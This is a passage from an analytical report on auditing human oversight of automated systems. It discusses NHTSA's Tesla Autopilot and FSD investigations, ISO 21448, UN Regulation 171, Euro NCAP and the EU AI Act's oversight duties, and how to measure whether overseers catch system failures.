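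Auditors can reduce this risk by including people who use the system and people who had no part in designing it. Carlucci's team tried to widen the search with a language model, which generated about 250 loss scenarios that a separate copy then sorted into general types. The researchers checked the output but warn that the model may have influenced which scenarios they considered. If the model misses the same things as the system under assessment, a long list could give false reassurance.

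The method also gives no probabilities. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their hazards because they had no data on how often the underlying events occur. Mylius argues that expert judgement may be the best option for severe events without precedent, where any precise number would be misleading. That argument is weaker for a hospital system that handles thousands of cases a year, where the auditor can use STPA to identify an assumed response and then measure the catch rate in a trial.

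The rest of the analysis depends on the control diagram, which may show how people are supposed to work rather than how they do. In the public documents they examined, Carlucci and colleagues found nobody named as responsible for four important actions, including pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it falls. Companies may have assigned these duties internally, but an analyst who filled in a plausible name would be adding another untested belief to the diagram.

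The researchers also expect different analysts to draw different diagrams and identify different hazards from the same material. An auditor should therefore compare the diagram with the workplace by watching overseers, checking what their screens show and asking them to carry out the commands the diagram assigns to them. For example, if a nurse has no button to stop an infusion pump, an arrow showing the nurse stopping the pump is wrong.

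Even skilled engineers can struggle with STPA. *Quality Control for RealWorld STPA* (2026) describes a government-funded project in which a talented and experienced team spent several years applying the method to an information system whose failure could have serious consequences. The project was not producing the expected results. To help decide whether it should continue, change direction or pause, auditors compared its work with SAE J3307, a 2025 standard that defines the steps of an STPA and what each should deliver. The audit took place partly because an influential person in the organisation happened to know the method.

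## Driver assistance, where a regulator found the gap to be a defect

Boeing's safety assessment relied on professionally trained pilots to step in. Driver assistance relies just as heavily on the driver, and carmakers sell it to anyone with a licence. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigated whether Tesla's Autopilot did enough to keep drivers attentive. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the case, reported a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

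Autopilot combines cruise control that keeps a set speed and slows down for the car in front with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Together they make up a Level 2 system, which means the car can steer, brake and accelerate in some conditions while the driver supervises the whole time.

### How NHTSA investigated

The agency had first looked at Teslas that ran into emergency vehicles. In June 2022, it widened the inquiry to ask whether Autopilot's design weakened the driver's supervision. The case covered about two million cars by the time the agency closed it.

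That August, NHTSA (2022) asked Tesla for records of individual crashes, including when the car had last warned the driver, whether it had detected hands on the wheel, and when the driver had braked or steered. It also asked whether drivers had used devices to fool the attention checks, and requested the evidence behind Tesla's design choices, such as how long drivers could take their hands off the wheel before a warning.

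Investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), they studied 446 in depth, using video from the cars' cameras, event data recorders and software logs. For the other 510, which were more recent, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some. They also drove Teslas and competing cars to compare the controls, and asked other manufacturers about their systems.

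They sorted the crashes as follows:

| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 |
| The driver apparently switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 |
| There was too little information to decide | 131 |
| Autopilot was not fully engaged, or the crash was unrelated | 81 |
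| The car was using a test version of Full Self-Driving | 75 |
| Other | 37 |

NHTSA based its conclusions on the 467 crashes in the first three rows and set the other 489 aside.

### What drivers did before the crashes

The 211 frontal crashes killed 14 people. Investigators had enough data on 109 of the crashes to work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes (54%), including 19 in which it was visible for more than ten seconds. It was visible for less than two seconds in only eight.

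At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 155 metres in five seconds, which is normally more than enough distance for an alert driver to stop on a dry road. Investigators judged the times afterwards, knowing what the car would hit, so a driver might have needed longer to recognise the danger, though five seconds still allows for some hesitation.

The missing data could also change the percentage. The 109 crashes came from 143 frontal crashes that investigators had studied in depth. The share would fall to 41% if the hazard was visible for less than five seconds in all of the other 34, and rise to 65% if it was visible for at least five seconds in all of them, so drivers often had time to respond in either case.

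In the 135 incidents where the records showed the driver's response, 82% of drivers didn't brake or braked less than a second before the crash, and 78% didn't steer or steered equally late. One Tesla hit the side of a lorry that was turning across a rural highway in Virginia. Another hit a child getting off a school bus in North Carolina. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time to avoid it, and could have avoided the child or at least reduced the force of the impact.

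These drivers had satisfied Tesla's pre-recall attention checks. An auditor who tested only whether the checks worked as designed could therefore have passed a system that let drivers stop supervising it.

### The name, the steering and the attention checks

NHTSA compared Autopilot with other Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak attention checks with few restrictions on use. Autopilot was easy to turn on and did much of the driving, which encouraged drivers to trust it, but it did too little to make sure they were paying attention.

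Autosteer may have discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving. When they tried to adjust the car's course by hand, they felt resistance, and if they pushed through it, Autosteer switched off. The other systems that investigators tested paused lane-keeping while the driver steered and then resumed it automatically.

In Teslas, cruise control stayed on after Autosteer switched off, so a driver who had overridden Autosteer by nudging the wheel could easily believe the car was still steering. This probably explains the 111 crashes that followed an accidental override. Investigators studied 55 of these crashes in depth, and 43 of them happened less than five seconds after the override. A driver could have understood what Autopilot could do and still have been wrong about whether it was on.

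NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot", which suggests that the driver is not in control. Other manufacturers generally use words such as "assist" or "team". The agency wrote that the name may lead drivers to think the system can do more than it can. That is a reasonable suspicion, but the agency didn't report an experiment in which drivers used the same car under different names, so it is unknown how much the name contributed.

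The evidence about drivers' expectations is generally indirect. NHTSA inferred them from crash records, the cars' design and existing research on partial automation, and its published account of the method mentions no survey of Tesla drivers. A driver who doesn't brake may believe that the car will stop by itself, but may also be asleep or looking at a phone, with no belief about the car either way. Automation bias and a long run of uneventful trips could both contribute. As a remedy, explaining the system's limits would help only drivers who misunderstood them.

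### What the crash records can't show

The 956 records cover only crashes, so they can't show how often drivers caught Autopilot's failures. When a driver takes over in time, there is usually no crash to report. For example, 211 crashes could result from 2,110 failures if drivers caught 90% of them, or from 211,000 if they caught 99.9%.

The records don't provide a reliable crash rate either. A Tesla can send crash data to the company only if it has a mobile connection and an undamaged antenna. Even then, the company mostly receives data on crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device. According to NHTSA, airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to American police. Investigators found crashes with Autopilot engaged that Tesla's system had not reported to the company.

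Tesla collects more data than other manufacturers, most of which wait for customers to report a crash. NHTSA considered this and decided that it didn't fully explain why Tesla looked worse in the reports. It also looked at how long each hazard had been visible and how the driver and car had responded, rather than relying on a simple comparison of rates. This evidence supports a finding that the design contributed to avoidable crashes, but it doesn't establish whether people crash more often with Autopilot than without it.

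Tesla has made much stronger claims in the other direction. Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* describes a Reuters investigation of the company's statements about Full Self-Driving (FSD), its more advanced system. Reuters found that Tesla had compared FSD crashes in which an airbag deployed with all crashes in the United States, including minor ones.

NHTSA's figure gives a rough idea of how much this could distort the result. If airbags deploy in 18% of crashes, a car that is no safer than any other will appear 5.6 times as safe in such a comparison:

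1 ÷ 0.18 = 5.6

Correcting for this alone would reduce a tenfold advantage to about 1.8 times. The correction is crude, because the 18% covers only crashes known to the police, and Reuters also pointed out that the average American car is much older than the average Tesla. A safety case that cites a crash rate should count the same kind of crash for both groups of cars and compare cars of similar age on similar roads.

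### The recall and the inquiry into whether it worked

On 12 December 2023, after several discussions with NHTSA, Tesla filed a recall that covered every car it had built with Autopilot. It acknowledged that the system's controls might be insufficient to prevent misuse, and offered a software update to make the warnings more effective and reduce confusion about which features were on. Tesla has maintained that responsibility stays with the driver. CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* reports that the company has said both Autopilot and FSD require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel.

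Both the driver and the manufacturer can be at fault, the driver for falling asleep and the manufacturer for a design that makes this easier and doesn't react when it happens. NHTSA described the misuse as foreseeable and identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which it apparently played a part.

When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it immediately opened another to assess the update. It knew of crashes in cars that already had the update, and its own early tests of such cars had raised concerns. Drivers also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. At that point, NHTSA had not concluded that the recall had failed.

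Later reports suggest that some drivers still don't pay attention. In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi cited 43 videos collected by NBC News, 17 of them from that year, of people who appeared to be asleep in moving Teslas. He asked NHTSA whether it had tested the safeguards with the cabin camera covered, or with drivers wearing hats or sunglasses to avoid detection. The videos show that the problem exists but not how common it is, since nobody knows how many sleeping drivers go unfilmed.

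A month later, a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), the driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but they had not confirmed that it was on. The car's logs should show whether it was, and might also show whether the driver monitoring detected that he was asleep.

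Tesla has meanwhile relaxed part of that monitoring. *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, describes version 15 of FSD, which Tesla began distributing in November 2026. Its camera can monitor drivers with hats and sunglasses in more conditions, but the checks are less strict in the driving profiles for higher speeds. Drivers have less time to respond at higher speeds, so Tesla would need good evidence that they still catch failures under the looser checks.

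### What Tesla may call its systems

California has gone further than NHTSA in regulating what Tesla calls its driver-assistance features. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* notes that a state law passed in 2022 effectively banned Tesla from marketing its cars as fully self-driving. In December 2025, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had misled customers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". The department threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars, but dropped the threat in February 2026 after the company changed its marketing in the state. By then, Tesla had added "Supervised" to the name of FSD.

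A better name may have little effect if the company's other statements still encourage people to expect too much. In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla about 15 public statements by the company and its chief executive, Elon Musk (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, responding to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". When a driver asked whether he could text while using FSD, Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes".

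NHTSA asked whether each statement matched FSD's design and test results, and whether it implied more capability than the system had. An auditor could check any company's advertising the same way, by comparing each claim with the relevant test result. Asking these questions does not mean NHTSA found the statements false, but a driver who believed the statement about all conditions would have no reason to take over in fog.

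### Whether the car notices that it can't see

NHTSA sent these questions as part of an investigation into a more specific failure. FSD can obey traffic signals and change lanes, but it is a Level 2 system and needs constant supervision. In mid-2021, Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It also added a degradation detection system, software meant to detect when the cameras' view is impaired.

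NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) announced on 18 March 2026 an engineering analysis of this software covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The agency had begun a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crashes. By March it had identified nine, one of them fatal, and was looking into six more.

In the crashes investigators reviewed, glare or airborne material such as dust had impaired the cameras. FSD either failed to detect the problem or warned the driver only immediately before impact. In further crashes identified from Tesla's answers, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

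This resembles silent input loss, in which part of the input disappears without an error message. Here the system still receives some of the picture, but it is too poor to show the vehicle ahead. The driver may see well through the windscreen, or may notice the glare and assume that the car can handle it. NHTSA suspects that the drivers may not have known that FSD had reached its limits or that they had to intervene.

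A warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to act:

time left for the driver = time from loss of view to impact − time the car takes to warn

Suppose dust hides a stopped lorry six seconds before a car would hit it. The driver has five seconds to respond if the car takes one second to detect the problem and sound an alert, but only one second if the car takes five, and an attentive person could still crash. NHTSA asked Tesla for the actual intervals: from when something obscures the view until the system detects it, from detection to the alert, and from the alert until FSD switches off. It also asked which conditions the system cannot detect at all.

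In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asked Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers' responses. The change could be justified, because drivers who hear a chime at every patch of sunlight may learn to ignore it. But a driver who is looking at the road, or at a phone, could miss a silent yellow message. Tests with drivers would have to show whether fewer false alarms make up for that risk.

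### The effect of Tesla's update

Tesla began to develop an improved detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla's own analysis was that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had installed the update or in which cars.

The agency is also examining a feature that Tesla calls direct photon counting. NHTSA notes that Tesla had publicly described it as a breakthrough that eliminates the effect of glare on the cameras. The agency has requested technical details, test results and a list of the cars that have the feature. It also wants to know whether the feature would have helped in each crash. An auditor checking such a claim would have to test the feature in the same glare, on each version of the hardware, and count both missed hazards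 and false alarms.

The count of nine crashes among more than three million vehicles is probably incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. Many of the three million cars may also rarely be driven with FSD. Failures should therefore be compared with the distance driven using FSD in glare, fog or dust, which is why NHTSA asked for mileage by driving mode and performance figures in those conditions.

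### Where the investigation stands

NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended Tesla's deadline for answering eight of the agency's 24 requests from 12 August to 23 September 2026. These included the requests on crash details, software changes and driver alerts. The August deadline did not change for the request most directly about the gap, which covers how far drivers' expectations of FSD in poor visibility match what it can do, and what research Tesla has used to find out.

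As of December 2026, there was no sign that NHTSA had ordered a recall or closed the case. An engineering analysis can lead to a recall or end without a finding of a defect. In a separate inquiry opened in October 2025, NHTSA is investigating 58 incidents in which cars using FSD broke traffic laws, for example by driving through red lights.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the visibility investigation's public page were either completely redacted or Tesla's requests for redaction. UA.News' *Tesla confirms Autopilot or FSD activity in fatal Florida crash* (2026) describes another example, from September. Tesla confirmed to NHTSA that one of its systems had been engaged, but it had the software version withheld from the public as confidential, along with its answer on whether the road was within the system's operating domain. Without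 that answer, an independent auditor can't tell whether the system failed on a road it was designed for or the driver used it on one it wasn't.

### ISO 21448 and hazards without a fault

Investigations like these start after people have crashed. Manufacturers can look for the same problems earlier with ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022. It deals with the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise even though no part has broken, such as when a working camera can't see through dust. The standard also covers misuse that a manufacturer can reasonably foresee, including a driver who stops supervising.

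The engineers first describe what the system should do and where it should work. They identify the harm it could cause, then look for weaknesses in the design and for triggering conditions, the circumstances that turn a weakness into dangerous behaviour. After changing the design or restricting the system's use, they test the system and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They keep looking for new hazards once customers have the product.

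The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. For a car that relies on cameras, the result might look like this:

| | Known to the engineers | Unknown to the engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | Low sun hides a stopped car | A pattern of dust that the system mistakes for an open road |
| Not hazardous | Light rain that the wipers clear | An unusual road sign that has no effect on the car |

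The aim is to reduce the number of cases in the hazardous row. Engineers can reduce known hazards through design changes and targeted tests, but they find unknown ones largely by testing in varied conditions. To claim with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once per million miles, they need about three million miles of driving without a failure. Those miles must include the relevant conditions, because three million miles in clear weather provide no evidence about glare.

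ISO 21448 doesn't set a maximum failure rate or a standard test that every car must pass. The manufacturer chooses and justifies the acceptable level of risk, and decides which kinds of misuse are foreseeable. A team that trusts drivers too much could therefore follow every step and still reach the wrong conclusion. An auditor could compare the team's list of foreseeable misuse with what drivers actually do, including in the company's own promotional videos. NHTSA lists one such video that shows drivers dancing, using a coffee maker, and moving their seats back until they can't reach the wheel.

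### UN Regulation 171 and approval before sale

UN Regulation 171, which applies in countries including those of the European Union, sets rules for "driver control assistance systems", which are broadly the same as Level 2 systems. It came into force in 2024, and later amendments let the systems do more, such as start certain manoeuvres themselves. The United States is not party to the underlying agreement and lets manufacturers certify their own cars.

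The regulation requires a system to monitor whether the driver is engaged. If the driver looks away for too long, or lets go of the wheel when the system requires hands on it, the warnings must become more insistent. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must make a controlled stop. The system must also detect when it reaches the limits of its operating domain and inform the driver, which NHTSA suspects FSD fails to do in glare and dust.

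An approval authority, or a technical service working for it, audits the manufacturer's safety documents and tests the car on a track and on public roads. Adding these tests makes the check stronger than a review of documents alone, because testers can look away from the road and time the warnings. But they can try only a limited number of situations. For the rest, they depend on the manufacturer's analysis and test results and, after approval, on its reports of safety problems.

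Those data need scrutiny. The Dutch vehicle authority approved FSD in 2026 and is seeking approval for the whole EU. Carscoops reports that a Tesla manager then told Swedish regulators that FSD could save 32,000 lives, a figure that uses American data and assumes every vehicle is replaced with a Tesla using FSD. The Swedish Transport Agency replied that it would "look behind headline figures". This exchange shows why an authority should calculate the important numbers itself, though it doesn't show that the Dutch decision was wrong.

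### Euro NCAP's balance between assistance and engagement

Euro NCAP, an independent organisation that tests cars for consumers, began to grade assisted driving in 2020. It scores how well the car helps with speed and steering and, separately, how well it keeps the driver involved. The second score covers attention monitoring, how clearly the car shows what is switched on, and how easily the driver can steer along with the system. It also takes account of the name and the marketing. In the method introduced in 2020, the lower of the two scores counts:

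assistance competence = the lower of vehicle assistance and driver engagement

For example, a car with 90 points for assistance and 40 for engagement would get 40, while a car with 70 for each would get 70. A manufacturer therefore gains nothing by making the car more capable unless it also keeps the driver engaged. The first car's imbalance is close to the mismatch NHTSA later found in Autopilot. Euro NCAP adds a third score for safety backup, which includes what the car does if the driver becomes unresponsive or a collision is imminent.

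In Euro NCAP's first round of tests, Tesla's Model 3 scored very well on assistance and safety backup. Its overall grade was "Moderate" because it scored poorly on driver engagement, and Euro NCAP criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting full automation. Euro NCAP thus identified much the same problem more than three years before the recall, using published criteria and without access to crash logs. But the grading is voluntary and meant to inform buyers, and a poor grade doesn't stop a manufacturer from selling the car.

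The three procedures leave different things to the manufacturer's word:

| Procedure | What it examines | What depends on the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Hazards from the design's limits and from foreseeable misuse | The list of misuse, the acceptable risk and most of the test results |
| UN Regulation 171 | Safety documents, warnings and behaviour in track and road tests | Evidence on untested conditions and reports of problems after sale |
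| Euro NCAP grading | The balance between assistance and driver engagement, plus safety backup | Performance outside the test scenarios and after later software updates |

### Whether any of this reduces misuse

No published study seems to show that any of the three has reduced misuse. Each can confirm that a car warns a driver who looks away, but none requires a trial measuring how many ordinary drivers notice a failure and respond in time after months of using the system without trouble. A car could meet the warning requirements even if its drivers learn to glance up just often enough to stop the warnings.

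Manufacturers could help answer the question, because they can change the monitoring by software update and already collect data from their cars. A company could send a stricter version to a randomly chosen half of its fleet a few weeks before the rest. During those weeks, it could compare how long drivers in each group look away and how often they brake late, over the same distance on the same types of road. It should also be able to see in the data whether the stricter version annoys people so much that they switch the system off or buy devices to defeat it.

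Such a comparison would still miss rare failures, so auditors would also need trials on a closed track or in a simulator. Drivers would use the system long enough to become comfortable, and it would then fail to react to a stopped vehicle, or lose its view in simulated glare without warning them. The catch rate for that situation would be the share of drivers who brake in time. Drivers in a trial know someone is watching, so the rate would probably be higher than on a familiar road late at night.

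## What law and standards require auditors to check

A carmaker can get approval for a driver assistance system without measuring how many ordinary drivers notice its failures in time. Regulators of AI in hospitals, offices and aircraft face a similar choice between requiring companies to give overseers correct information and requiring evidence that overseers hold correct beliefs. The information is much easier to check, because an auditor only has to read the manual.

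The European Union's AI Act is the broadest of these laws. It divides responsibility between providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, such as hospitals and employers, which use them. Most of its requirements concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Annex I lists existing product laws, including those on medical devices, and AI that performs a safety function in certain products covered by those laws also counts as high-risk.

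The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that in July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act and moved the date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in Annex I products, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* gives the date as 2 August 2028. The Act mostly does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, but the Council of the EU expects corresponding requirements to be added later to the laws for such products.

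### What overseers must be able to understand

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions that come with a system to state its purpose, its tested accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. When appropriate, they must also specify the input data and give results for particular groups of people. Good instructions could correct mistaken beliefs about what a system receives, what its answers are based on and which cases it can handle. The instructions must also describe the measures for human oversight, but Article 13 does not require a catch rate.

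The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to supply the system in such a way that overseers "are enabled" to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act can be read in two ways, and it sets no test or pass mark that would settle which is right. It requires that the people overseeing a system be enabled to understand it. A provider could arguably meet this requirement with a clear manual, a training course and a suitable screen, even if a recruiter never opened the manual. But the article also requires a design that people can oversee "effectively", and a provider could hardly claim this if trained recruiters kept approving obvious errors.

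Making overseers aware of automation bias is also a weak goal, because they can know about the bias and still be subject to it. In Qazi's trial, wrong AI advice lowered doctors' scores even though they had been trained to judge AI output.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 adds a firmer rule. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in policing and border control. If each person catches 40% of false matches independently, together they catch 64%:

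1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64

If the second person simply agrees with the first, the catch rate stays at 40%. The British language-test case shows this danger is real, because two staff members had to agree there too. An auditor should check whether the second reviewer can see the first one's decision.

Articles 9 and 15 deal mainly with the system. Article 15 requires "appropriate" accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which leaves the provider to justify a threshold. Article 9 requires a process for managing risks throughout the system's life, including risks from foreseeable misuse. If the provider's risk analysis counts human review as a safeguard, an auditor has good reason to ask for evidence that the review works.

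*EU AI Act human oversight*, an independent guide, notes that Article 26 also makes deployers responsible for the competence, training, authority and support of their overseers. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that postponed the dates, weakens a more general duty on AI literacy. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, but now only have to take measures to support its development. A company could therefore comply by offering a course, even if its staff learned nothing from it.

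### Which systems providers may assess themselves

A conformity assessment is how a provider shows that a product meets legal requirements before selling it or putting it into use. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, the provider does this itself for every Annex III category except biometrics, without a notified body (an independent organisation authorised to assess products).

Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* requires the provider to verify its own quality management system, examine its own technical documentation, and confirm that its development process and monitoring plans match that documentation. The company that sells a hiring program therefore decides whether recruiters can understand the program well enough.

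Providers of biometric systems may assess their own systems if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. Otherwise, a notified body must do the assessment. AI in a medical device goes through the assessment required by medical device law.

A notified body is more independent than the provider, but it does not necessarily see better evidence about the people who oversee the system. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. If the documentation contains no trial with users, the notified body has to notice the omission and ask for one.

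Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that internal auditing is insufficient and easily becomes "safety-washing". They want an independent board to maintain audit standards, as similar bodies do in accounting, aviation and nuclear energy. They reason from these other industries and do not compare internal and external audits of the same AI systems. But a provider has a clear conflict of interest when it checks whether overseers understand its product, because if they don't, it may have to redesign the product and delay the sale.

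### The missing standards

Harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that support a particular law, could make Article 14 much more precise. Once the European Commission has published a reference to one in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow it are presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been working on prEN 18229-1, a draft that covers logging, transparency and human oversight.

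In June 2026, the European Parliament and Council acknowledged that delays to the standards had made compliance harder than expected. A provider without a harmonised standard to follow must describe its own solution in the technical documentation. Two providers of similar hiring programs could therefore both claim to meet Article 14, one after a trial with 50 recruiters and the other after writing a manual.

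The eventual standard could also leave this difference in place. It would narrow the difference only if it specified when providers need evidence from users, which tasks to test and how to set a pass mark. If it only listed the contents of a training course, audits would become more uniform but no better at finding mistaken beliefs.

### Three kinds of evidence for one duty

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) turns Articles 9 to 15 and the rules on technical documentation into 94 requirements and 488 questions, which give an idea of what a thorough document review could look like. The team developed the list with staff from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo for recruitment systems that use another company's language model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist.

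For the duty to enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limitations, one question on the list is whether they have received documentation or training, which a provider can answer with attendance records. Other questions are more demanding, such as how the provider verifies that people interpret the output correctly, and which tests, drills or usability studies demonstrate that overseers can detect anomalies and override the system.

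Suppose the program that reads CVs drops the second column of any two-column layout, so some experienced applicants appear never to have had a job. An auditor could check the duty in three ways:

| Procedure | Evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | The instructions describe the problem, and training records show that recruiters were told about it | Whether the description is complete and whether recruiters remember it |
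| Technical test | The auditor submits the same CVs in one and two columns and compares the extracted text and the scores | Whether recruiters notice that a work history is missing |
| User trial | Recruiters review shortlists from which good applicants have disappeared because of the problem, and the auditor counts how many they restore in time | How often the problem occurs in service and whether other layouts cause it |

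The technical test is a form of input ablation, and the user trial is a seeded-error trial. Their results can differ widely from those of the document review. In an illustrative case, all 20 recruiters have attended the training, 16 can describe the problem when asked, and seven restore the missing applicants in the trial. The document review would give a result of 100%, compared with 35% for the trial.

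If those seven are all among the 16, nine recruiters know about the problem but don't act on it. Teaching them about two-column layouts again probably wouldn't help much. Showing them the original CV beside the extracted text might help more, and the auditor could repeat the trial to find out.

The provider may also be unable to describe the limits of a model it bought from another company. Punzi and colleagues point out that developers of general-purpose models are only required to give such customers high-level information, less than the authorities can obtain. The law requires the two companies to specify the necessary information and technical access in a written agreement, but the EU's AI Office had not yet published the voluntary model contract terms meant to help them draft one. Even an honest, well-written manual can therefore omit an important weakness. The provider can find some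 of these weaknesses by testing the finished system.

The team has not yet evaluated the list with users in real recruitment, and no job applicants helped to write it. A provider may also focus on having an answer to each of the 488 questions, even though the few about tests with overseers matter most for the gap between what the AI can do and what people expect of it.

### Whether anyone can audit understanding

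Researchers who have studied these duties doubt that they are easy to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) treats awareness of automation bias and a proper understanding of the system as parts of effective oversight, but it remains difficult to define when oversight is effective. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen, but it cannot stop a hospital from giving each reviewer 200 cases a day.

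Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) object in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* that Article 14 relies on people overseeing algorithms effectively, although research has found that they often do it badly. They also criticise the law for using "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" as if they meant the same thing. Some of their quotations come from the Commission's 2021 proposal, and the final law gives more detail about what overseers need. Their main objection still applies, because listing the abilities overseers should have doesn't show that overseers have them.

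An auditor can't observe awareness directly, but can measure whether people follow wrong advice. It is harder to decide what share of errors reviewers should catch and who is responsible if they catch too few. The auditor can help assign responsibility by testing reviewers both with plenty of time and at their normal workload. If they catch 80% of planted errors with plenty of time but only 35% at their normal workload, the screen and the instructions are probably adequate, and the deployer needs to change the workload. If they catch 35% under both conditions, the provider should look at its design first.

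Auditors can therefore check the duties, but only in a particular workplace and with people who do the job. A provider's trial before sale can show that the product is usable, but not that every later customer will use it with enough staff.

### How American regulators test medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closer to requiring evidence of what users understand. Its guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) describes human-factors validation, a trial in which representative users perform critical tasks with the final version of a device in realistic conditions. A task is critical if doing it wrongly, or not doing it, could cause serious harm. Testers record mistakes and near misses, then ask participants what caused them. They also question participants about knowledge that can't be observed during the tasks, such as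 the meaning of a warning.

For an AI system that reads X-rays, a manufacturer could list recognising an unreliable result as a critical task. The trial would then test radiologists' beliefs as well as their ability to operate the software. But the manufacturer chooses the critical tasks, and may leave this one out if it assumes radiologists will spot bad results. Boeing's simulator tests had a similar weakness, because they left out the accompanying alerts.

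The guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. This is a reasonable number for finding common design faults. A screen that misleads 10% of users has a 79% chance of misleading at least one of 15 participants. But 15 is too few to establish a high catch rate, because even if all of them notice a planted failure, the result shows with 95% confidence only that at least about 82% of users would notice it. A safety case that assumes a rate of 90% or more would need a larger trial.

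In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that treats information users lack or misunderstand as a source of risk. It recommends evaluating whether users can find, understand and apply what they need to know, so a company that follows it has to do more than show that the label was accurate. FDA guidance is not binding, even when final, and manufacturers may justify another approach.

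### What European aviation guidance adds

In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which covers systems that assist people and systems that work with them as a team. Under this guidance, applicants should define the conditions in which the system may operate, called its operating domain, and monitor whether it stays within them. They should also tell users about unsafe operating conditions early enough for them to respond.

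Live warnings address a weakness of written instructions. A pilot may have read months ago that a camera-based landing aid is unreliable in low sun, but needs to know during the approach that the sun is now too low. A live warning corrects the pilot's belief at that moment, but only if the system detects the condition, which Tesla's software allegedly failed to do in glare and dust.

EASA also wants explanations that suit the task, the situation and the user's expertise. An engineer investigating a fault might want to see which parts of an image influenced the system, while a pilot with ten seconds to decide might need only "runway not identified". The user should be able to judge from the explanation whether the system's output is appropriate. An auditor can test this by giving pilots correct and incorrect outputs with their explanations and measuring whether they reject the incorrect ones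 more often than they would without an explanation. Asking pilots how helpful they found the explanations would be a poor substitute, since longer explanations in Steyvers's study made people more confident but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

The concept paper is non-binding guidance for applicants. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on more formal specifications for trustworthy AI, partly to prepare aviation for requirements like those of the AI Act.

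### Whether small providers can afford user trials

User trials take professionals away from their work, and a company with ten employees may struggle to recruit and pay them. The European Parliament and Council accepted the general argument about cost when they weakened the duty on AI literacy, citing the burden on smaller companies.

The cost depends heavily on the trial's design. If a provider asks 15 recruiters to spend two hours each on prepared cases, and needs another 60 hours to prepare the cases and analyse the results, the 90 hours cost €4,500 at €50 an hour. A trial in which errors are as rare as in real use costs more. The earlier example of a seeded-error trial, with 2,900 cases at three minutes each, would take 145 hours, or €7,250 before preparation. Doctors would cost several times as much as recruiters.

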